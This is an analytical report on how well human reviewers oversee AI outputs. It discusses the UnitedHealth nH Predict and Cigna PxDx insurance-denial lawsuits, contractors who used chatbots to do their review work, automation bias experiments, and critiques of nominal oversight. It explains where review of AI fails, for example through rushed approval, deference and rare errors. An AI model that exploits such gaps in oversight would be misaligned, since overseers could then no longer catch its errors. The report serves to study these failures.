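Companies may depart from their stated ethics because nobody checks what their models produce. One way to test this is to ask which departures would disappear if companies added competent reviewers and changed nothing else.

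If someone at Deloitte had reviewed the model's output, they would have looked up the references and removed the invented ones. Nobody at the firm wanted those references there, so the reviewer would have met no resistance.

Human review would prevent only some of the bank's unfair refusals. Officers who read every file and caught 60% of the mistakes would save most of the electricians from unfair refusal, and would soon notice that the assistant was misreading seasonal income. But the assistant would keep recommending refusals until somebody retrained it, which the officers can't order. Their advice might be ignored, as happened to most of the algorithm auditors in the survey that Ali and colleagues cite. A lending department that was too rushed to test the assistant before launch might still be too rushed to fix it.

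Human review of outputs would do nothing to correct Google's departure from its 2018 pledge on weapons. If Google now helped to build a guided missile, a reviewer of the missile's outputs could report only that it was hitting its targets. Review wouldn't help at the bank either if the directors had known from the start that the assistant was unfair to the self-employed and had launched it because it saved money, since they would learn nothing new from the officers' reports.

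A lack of review therefore explains fairly well why a company's practice can depart from its stated ethics for months without anyone there noticing. It doesn't explain why the company chose the deployment. Companies often decide to deploy a model and to forgo review at the same time, as Google did when it decided to show summaries that nobody could read first. In those cases, the lack of review is part of the decision that needs explaining.

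Departures from stated ethics and a lack of review may also have the same cause. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports on a study by the consulting firm EY, in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY advises companies on governance, so it has an interest in a high figure, and respondents may have counted a single bypass. But a company that skips its own procedures to launch sooner will probably also skimp on checking outputs, for the same reason. We would then find the worst departures at companies with the least review even if the lack of review had caused none of them, which is the same problem as with Enhesa's fines.

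Someone might object that persistence and choice are not easy to separate, because a company that expected its faults to be found would choose differently in the first place. I think this is largely right, and the formula helps show why.

Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour, so a three-minute check costs $2. If each check has a 0.3% chance of catching a fault, each fault caught costs about $670. A company that cares only about money will pay for review if an uncaught fault costs it more than that. The electrician's lost job costs the bank nothing, so review looks like a waste of money. A €250,000 fine would far exceed the cost of catching a fault. Techdirt quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

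Without review, the bank also has no record of the assistant's faults, so the assistant looks like a success. When the directors consider using it for mortgages, they see how much officers' time it saves but not the customers it wrongly refused. The lack of review makes them more likely to approve this second use, though it didn't cause the first.

Human review can also lead a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have rejected. A bank's release committee that worries about a loan assistant may approve it because an officer will read every refusal. If the officers catch 60% of the assistant's mistakes, the committee has accepted the other 40%, perhaps without realising it. To know whether this leaves customers worse off, the bank would need to measure, before the launch, how many mistakes the officers made when they decided the loans themselves.

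## Reviewers who approve without deciding: health insurance denials

A bank that keeps its loan officers can still refuse loans without anyone really deciding to, if the officers' review is only a formality. Several large American health insurers face lawsuits that accuse them of something very similar.

The fullest public record concerns UnitedHealth Group and a tool called nH Predict. Elderly patients who had Medicare Advantage plans, and the estates of others, have sued the company. In these plans, a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people over 65. UnitedHealth refused or stopped paying for care that the patients' doctors had recommended after a serious illness or injury. No court has yet decided what part nH Predict played in those decisions.

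### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the results. The tool estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they may regain there, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital.

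These estimates are useful for planning. If a patient will probably go home in 17 days, someone can order a walking frame and arrange a carer in time. But even a perfectly accurate estimate would make a bad limit on coverage. If half of all similar patients need more than 17 days, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off half of them too soon.

### Who decides, according to UnitedHealth

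According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient's care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed doctors with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. UnitedHealth says the director reviews the patient's clinical information, applies Medicare's criteria and decides without relying on nH Predict.

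The company has said much the same since the lawsuit began. In November 2023, it told Payerchin (*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, 2023) that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". In 2026, it told InsuranceNewsNet (*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*) that medical directors, not AI, make these decisions.

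On this account, the medical directors are in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because no denial can go out without one of them. But coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date when they will next review whether a patient needs to stay, although UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. On that date, the coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a director.

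The tool could therefore affect denials even if every director ignored it. A patient whose review falls on day 15 can lose coverage more than a week earlier than an identical patient whose review falls on day 25. This isn't improper in itself, since somebody has to choose a date and Medicare requires periodic assessments. But it means the algorithm could influence who loses care even if only doctors deny it.

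### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set staff a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. They rely on an investigation by the news site STAT, which Healthcare Finance News summarises. UnitedHealth denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

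A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. On a projected stay of 20 days, it would allow about five hours. Applying the target to a coordinator's average instead of to each patient would be less absurd, but still tight. A coordinator with 50 such patients would have 1,000 projected days and ten days to spare, so a single patient who needed two more weeks would exceed the whole allowance. The coordinator couldn't deny that patient's care but could refer the case to a director, and the target would give them a reason to do so.

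Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days there were not medically necessary. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate alleges that UnitedHealth made its decision without reviewing his physical therapist's notes, which recorded weakness and reduced movement. The company denies this. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her.

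### The case in court

The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, filed the lawsuit in Minnesota in November 2023, and more patients joined later. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the other two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. A judge has to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't mean he believed them.

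The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had made a specific promise, which this report calls a commitment. UnitedHealth told customers in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care "based on the appropriateness of care and service and existence of coverage". The court has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that commitment.

If the evidence showed that doctors approved denials without reading the files, UnitedHealth could still argue that a physician had made each decision, but the second half of its promise would make that defense difficult. UnitedHealth told customers what its staff would base their decisions on, which Anthropic's principle about final decisions does not do. A doctor who hasn't looked at a patient's records can hardly have judged whether the care was appropriate.

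The two sides then argued about which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

- policies and training material on nursing facility claims, going back to January 2017;
- documents about how nH Predict works, what savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, and whether anyone designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions;
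- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors;
- the records and membership of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, where they concern nH Predict.

The court refused to make UnitedHealth disclose nH Predict's source code and underlying data, or the company's overall profits. It also did not decide the main question, whether the tool determines coverage, and wrote that the parties could argue it later.

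The order cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is a finding, not an allegation, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's staff and software on the same day, 1 July 2019, so stricter reviewers could have produced the same increase without any algorithm. The training and disciplinary records should help distinguish the two explanations.

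UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents. In September 2026, it again denied the central allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of all similar patients. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

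### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It doesn't come from comparing the tool's predictions with what patients needed. The plaintiffs state it only "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand, and UnitedHealth denies it.

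Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20, and 18 of those appeals succeed. That is a 90% reversal rate, but nobody has examined the other 9,980 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if those 9,980 were all correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

The answer depends on who appeals. If the appeal bodies always decide correctly, each row of this table produces the same 20 appeals and 18 reversals:

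| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | Chance that a wrongly denied patient appeals, compared with a rightly denied one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 of 1,000 | 2 of 9,000 | 81 times as high |
| 50% | 18 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 | 9 times as high |
| 90% | 18 of 9,000 | 2 of 1,000 | The same |
| 95% | 18 of 9,500 | 2 of 500 | About half as high |

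The 90% reversal rate on appeal equals the true error rate only if patients with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. Patients with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 90%. But the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth counts on patients being too ill or too poorly informed to appeal, and if the sickest patients suffer the worst decisions, the true rate could be above 90%. An error rate as low as 10% would produce a 90% reversal rate only if patients with a good case were 81 times as likely to appeal, which few people would expect.

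The figure is weaker still if, as the plaintiffs also allege, UnitedHealth usually agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a federal administrative law judge. A reversal at that stage would then show that the company chose not to contest the appeal, not that a judge found the denial wrong. Several of the plaintiffs also lost appeals at earlier stages. Kell won her first in September 2023 but lost the next in October, when the reviewing organisation found that she no longer needed skilled nursing care.

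The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage, where insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

These figures cover every insurer and every type of treatment, so they can't give an error rate for nH Predict either. They do show that at least 300,000 denials, nearly one in ten, were overturned on appeal, regardless of how many of the unchallenged 88% were wrong. Some of the overturned denials may have been reasonable when they were made, because a doctor can supply a missing document on appeal. Even so, one in ten is a lot for decisions that can end someone's care.

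Independent doctors could estimate the share of unappealed denials that were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. About 400 files would be enough for an estimate accurate to within five percentage points.

That still wouldn't show whether UnitedHealth's own doctors had made the decisions themselves. The reversals don't prove a lack of human review, although the plaintiffs argue that they do, because doctors who read every page will still lose many appeals if they apply too strict a standard. Reversals would also be rare if the doctors read nothing and followed accurate software.

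In November 2026, UnitedHealth released an audit of its insurance business. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the audit examined how the company writes the medical policies that guide its coverage decisions, and found few faults. It did not examine how staff apply those policies, so it doesn't show how reviewers handle denials.

### Cigna's PxDx

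Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter reports it, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim per second. No court has tested this allegation yet. If it is accurate, the doctors can't have read the patients' files before denying their claims.

Cigna replies that PxDx was not AI and served to speed up payment. PxDx may not have been AI, but a doctor who signs a batch of denials unread has exercised no judgement over them, whether they came from a neural network or a simple list of billing codes. Faster payment is a good reason to let software approve valid claims automatically, but it doesn't explain why doctors should sign the software's denials without reading them.

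A better defence would be that some denials need no medical judgement. If a plan covers one eye test a year and a patient claims for two, the insurer can deny the second claim just by applying the rule. A doctor might spend a week checking that such rules are sound and then reasonably let software apply them. But that doctor has done a release review of the rules, not an output review of each claim, and the insurer should say so. The distinction matters even more where the law requires a clinician to decide each denial.

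### Contractors who used AI to review AI

People can also fail to review outputs when the company wants them to. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) summarises an investigation that the news site 404 Media published in September. Contractors on OpenAI-related projects were supposed to review, rate and critique AI outputs, including ChatGPT's. Several lost their jobs or assignments for using AI to do the work, which the rules explicitly banned.

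These contractors may have been able to judge the outputs themselves, in which case this wasn't nominal review, but the result is similar. Every output would be recorded as reviewed by a person, so the review share *r* would appear to be 100%. If the contractors had passed a third of their work to a chatbot, the true share would be at most two-thirds. The chatbot might also miss the same mistakes as the model under review, especially if the two had similar training.

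The insurance plaintiffs describe a company that punished its staff for departing from the software's output. Here, the people paying for the reviews wanted independent judgement and didn't always get it. Reviewers have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot if it lets them finish sooner, whatever the rules are. The resulting review may also look better than an honest one, because a chatbot can write a long, detailed critique in seconds, so a well-written file is poor evidence that somebody thought about the case.

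### Signs of nominal review

Four signs are more informative than the file, though each can have an innocent explanation.

The time a reviewer spends on a case should bear some relation to the time it takes to read the evidence. Cigna's alleged one second is too short for any claim that needs medical judgement. If all 122 of UnitedHealth's medical directors spent 1,800 hours a year on reviews, they would have about 220,000 hours between them. That would allow more than an hour per case for 200,000 cases a year, but under seven minutes for two million. The time available would be somewhat shorter because the directors also handle cases for other insurers. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many notices ending coverage it issued, which would make this rough estimate much better. A generous average can still include a few rushed days, and a reviewer with plenty of time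 may defer to the machine anyway out of automation bias.

*Penalties for disagreeing.* Medicare doesn't cover nursing facility stays that patients don't need, so an insurer has a legitimate reason to notice a coordinator who approves everything. But penalizing employees for departing from the software, regardless of whether they were right, is a warning sign. An investigator could compare how the company treated employees who wrongly overrode the tool with how it treated those who wrongly followed it. If only the first group were punished, staff would quickly learn to agree with the tool. The disciplinary records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may allow this comparison.

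Near-total agreement between reviewers and a tool means little without an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong, and appealed cases alone can't provide one. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those mistakes, they should overturn about 6% of its recommendations. If they overturn only 0.1%, they are catching at most one mistake in a hundred. But if the tool is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same overturn rate could mean that they catch every mistake. At UnitedHealth, there seems to be no public figure even for how often the medical directors overturn what a coordinator or the tool has suggested.

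*No access to the evidence.* A loan officer who sees the assistant's recommendation but not the electrician's accounts has no basis for disagreeing with it. It is almost as bad if the accounts take twenty minutes to request. This sign is probably the easiest to check afterwards, because many record systems log which documents a user opened and when. If UnitedHealth's system does, an investigator could check whether the director who ended Lokken's coverage had opened his physical therapist's notes.

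## Why attentive reviewers still miss errors

A reviewer with plenty of time, the whole file and full authority to disagree can still approve a faulty output. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece would correct a plainly wrong grade.

Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, along with a list showing which of its five answers were right and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the exercise deserved an 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was right and it deserved a 2. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had. Every teacher then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

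When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.58 points away if it supposedly came from an AI. The AI label therefore widened the gap by about 14% in the raw averages, and by 22%, the published headline figure, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

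The label mattered less than the headline implies, because teachers corrected too little of the error with either label. The harsh suggestion, a 5, was three points too low. On average, teachers who attributed it to a colleague removed a little over half of that error, and those who attributed it to an AI removed a little under half, although they only had to count to find the fair grade. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5. Some teachers may have thought that one wrong answer deserved a heavier penalty.

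It is also unclear why a harsh AI got more deference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness as competence. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which doesn't fit this explanation well, although they gave these ratings only after grading. Deference to the harsh AI was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

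A refusal is a harsh recommendation, so if the result carries over to the bank, its loan officers would be worst at correcting the mistakes that hurt applicants like the electrician. Whether it carries over is far from certain, because the survey was about one invented exercise, which differs greatly from a loan decision.

### An answer already on the screen

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission by accepting the assistant's mistaken refusal of a loan, and an error of omission by missing a forged bank statement that the assistant didn't flag. Most of the experiments measure only errors of commission. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names, and that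 its technical, psychological and social causes can interact.

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An officer who reads the electrician's file without first seeing a recommendation has to work out what his accounts show. One who has already read "refuse: irregular income" is more likely to check whether the accounts are consistent with a refusal. They are, because irregular income can be a sign of a bad risk, but it can also result from seasonal work.

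*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

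The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions also raise radiologists' scores. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of people who get no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Doctors make the same mistake with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3%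 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got sound advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the misled doctors averaged only about 62% on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The age of ChatGPT-4o hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

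Seeing the outcomes of their decisions doesn't reliably help people notice an AI's errors. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues, in which doctors treated fictional patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into strong and weak responders to a medicine. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with or without the medicine. The doctors saw these outcomes but didn't realize that the medicine was ineffective, and they did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study. People may also be poor judges of how much bad advice has misled them. In an experiment with a deliberately biased AI, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that participants who made more errors by following the advice tended to rate it as more helpful.

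### Advice that fits what the reviewer already believes

Reviewers may follow advice when it matches a prior belief, such as a stereotype, and discount it when it doesn't, a pattern called selective adherence. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands by showing participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in the strict sense.

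In another experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, they found neither bias. They ran that study shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more cautious. Selective adherence is therefore possible but not established.

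If it does occur, an average detection rate can hide it. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants, whether they are salaried or self-employed. The loan officers half believe that self-employed people are unreliable, so they catch 80% of the wrong refusals of salaried applicants but only 40% of those of self-employed applicants. After review, the bank wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy salaried applicants and 3% of creditworthy self-employed ones. The review has reduced errors for both groups but created a threefold difference between them that the assistant didn't have. A bank that promised to treat every customer fairly could miss this difference if it looked only at its overall detection rate.

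### Errors that read well

People often judge how carefully a text was prepared by how well it is written, so spelling mistakes in a report make a manager suspicious of its figures. A language model writes just as smoothly when its facts are wrong, so reviewers lose that warning, and an invented reference looks much like a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. NEJM Clinician writes of a "fluency trap", but the trial in Pakistan can't show that one exists, because the sound advice was fluent too.

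The nearest evidence, on which errors people catch, comes from *Bias in the Loop*. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results came with a wrong figure.

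Participants caught 82% of the typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference, and Beck and colleagues think this may be because people were already trying. People who had been more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors, but they also changed more correct figures.

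Half of the participants in this experiment had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they let more wrong figures through than the other participants did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reasonably cites this as an example of people taking mental shortcuts. But the same participants also changed fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work made them more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong.

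Because reviewers catch 82% of typing errors but only 31% of misread rules, a company that adopts a better model may find that its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them typing errors and half misread rules. Reviewers would catch about 56 and miss 44. If the next version makes no typing errors but misreads just as many rules, they would catch about 15 of the remaining 50 errors and miss 35. The number of errors that reach customers falls by only a fifth, although the model makes half as many, and the detection rate drops from 56% to 31% even though the reviewers are as good as before.

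### When almost nothing is wrong

Errors were common in all these experiments. They made up 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions, three of six diagnoses and four of seven emissions figures. In the invented company described earlier, only one output in 200 was faulty. An officer there could read 150 files in a row without finding anything wrong, and would probably look at the next one less closely.

Psychologists have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a loan file is a different task, so these percentages don't apply to it, but detection rates in AI experiments probably overstate the share of errors reviewers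 would catch in a workplace where the AI is nearly always right.

Beck and colleagues found no effect of this kind. Some participants began with three correct suggestions and others with three wrong ones, and both groups did equally well afterwards. But three suggestions are a very short history compared with months of doing the same review work.

Rarity also makes it harder for review to do more good than harm. Let *e* be the error rate and *d* the detection rate, as before, and let *f* be the fraction of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. If they check everything, and overturning a wrong output puts it right, they remove errors from a fraction *e* × *d* of the outputs and add errors to a fraction (1 − *e*) × *f*. The total number of errors falls only if

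*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

To fix more errors than they introduce, reviewers must be sufficiently more likely to overturn a wrong output than a right one. The required ratio is about 2.3 when 30% of outputs are wrong and 199 when 0.5% are wrong. At the 0.5% rate, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors must overturn less than about 0.3% of the correct outputs.

A reviewer who defers to a very accurate tool is therefore not necessarily lazy. An officer whose objections are mostly mistaken has good reason to object less often, which lowers both *d* and *f*. This may even improve the officer's overall accuracy, but the electrician is still worse off because his is one of the few cases in which an objection would have been right.

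### Skills that checking doesn't keep up

A loan officer who has never decided an application without the AI assistant may not know what a sound one from a self-employed builder looks like. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to oversee an AI by practising the work it has taken over, so better AI can weaken oversight by leaving them less practice. In one of its examples, a lawyer spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and gradually loses the ability to sense when someone has deliberately left out a clause.

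This is an argument rather than a measured result, but some evidence from medicine supports it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also using the AI as an aid, not checking its finished work. A reviewer who only approves or rejects outputs would presumably get even less practice.

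Skill loss could take years to show up in a company's figures. Officers who learned to assess loans before the company introduced the assistant will still catch its mistakes for a while, so an early test of the detection rate may look reassuring. The rate could then fall as they forget, retire or train successors who have only ever checked the assistant's work.

### Do people improve on the AI at all?

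*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what output review involves.

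The average conceals two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (+0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding people made the result worse than leaving it to the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
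|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who found it hard to spot a fake review had little basis for deciding when the AI had misjudged one.

These results are dated because the experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly tested much weaker AI than companies use today. The finding about relative skill may well still hold. If it does, its implications for review are worse now, because the AI alone outperforms the person checking it on many more tasks.

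Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgments. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two. A bank that responded to automation bias by telling its officers to distrust the assistant could lead them to give its output too little weight.

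Companies also want more from review than overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues compared performance on the measures that researchers had chosen, which usually count every error equally. An officer who makes the bank's decisions slightly less accurate on average might still prevent the few disastrous ones, or be able to explain a refusal to the customer. A bank would have to check whether its officers do either.

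### Legitimacy and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that unreliable review can be worse than no review, because it makes faulty or controversial algorithms easier to adopt. Governments can answer objections by promising a human check, without fixing the algorithm.

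The same can happen in a company. The bank's release committee, for example, approves the assistant because an officer will read every refusal. Otherwise, the committee might have sent the assistant back for retraining.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. In fairness, this demanding standard should also apply to decisions made without the algorithm. If the bank's officers wrongly refused 8% of creditworthy electricians before they had the assistant, and the assistant with poor review wrongly refuses 4%, blocking it would leave electricians worse off.

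In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame for its failure even when they had very little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the mistakes of operators and pilots who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

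The loan officer is in the same position. Her name is on the decision to refuse the electrician, so an internal inquiry would start with her and could correctly find that she missed the error. But the bank had given her an assistant that was right 199 times out of 200, shown her the assistant's answer before she opened the accounts, and relied on her to notice the exception.

Blame doesn't always fall on the person closest to the error. Deloitte's chief executive in Australia, for example, signed the apology for the firm's invented references. Reviewers should still bear some responsibility, because accountability seems to affect how strongly people defer to a machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it is difficult to hold reviewers responsible for looking at the evidence without also blaming them for an error rate that the company chose.

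### Where people do catch errors

A natural reply to Green is that these results are averages over badly designed checks. If reviewers catch 40% of the faults and rarely overturn correct outputs, removing the reviewers would let all the faults through. In that case, poor performance is a reason to improve the check. People in some workplaces have also done much better than the experiments suggest.

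The best-documented case began in August 2016, when Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. The staff decided which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show the wrong score for some calls, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the staff's decisions with both the score they saw and the score they should have seen.

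Staff decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the understated group, compared with 15% of the rest, so the staff's suspicions were usually sound.

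The staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the conditions, but they suggest why the staff did well. The staff had heard the call and could look up the correct data in the county's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. Many may never have realised that a score was wrong. They had other evidence that the child was at risk, and acted on it.

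Independent knowledge of the case also seems to help with medical notes. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who remembers the appointment can see when the note gives the wrong dose. The paper warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

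It is less clear how much expertise and real stakes help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. But the Greek teachers and Pakistani doctors deferred to bad advice even though grading and diagnosing were part of their jobs. The cases were invented, so they might have taken more care with a real pupil or patient.

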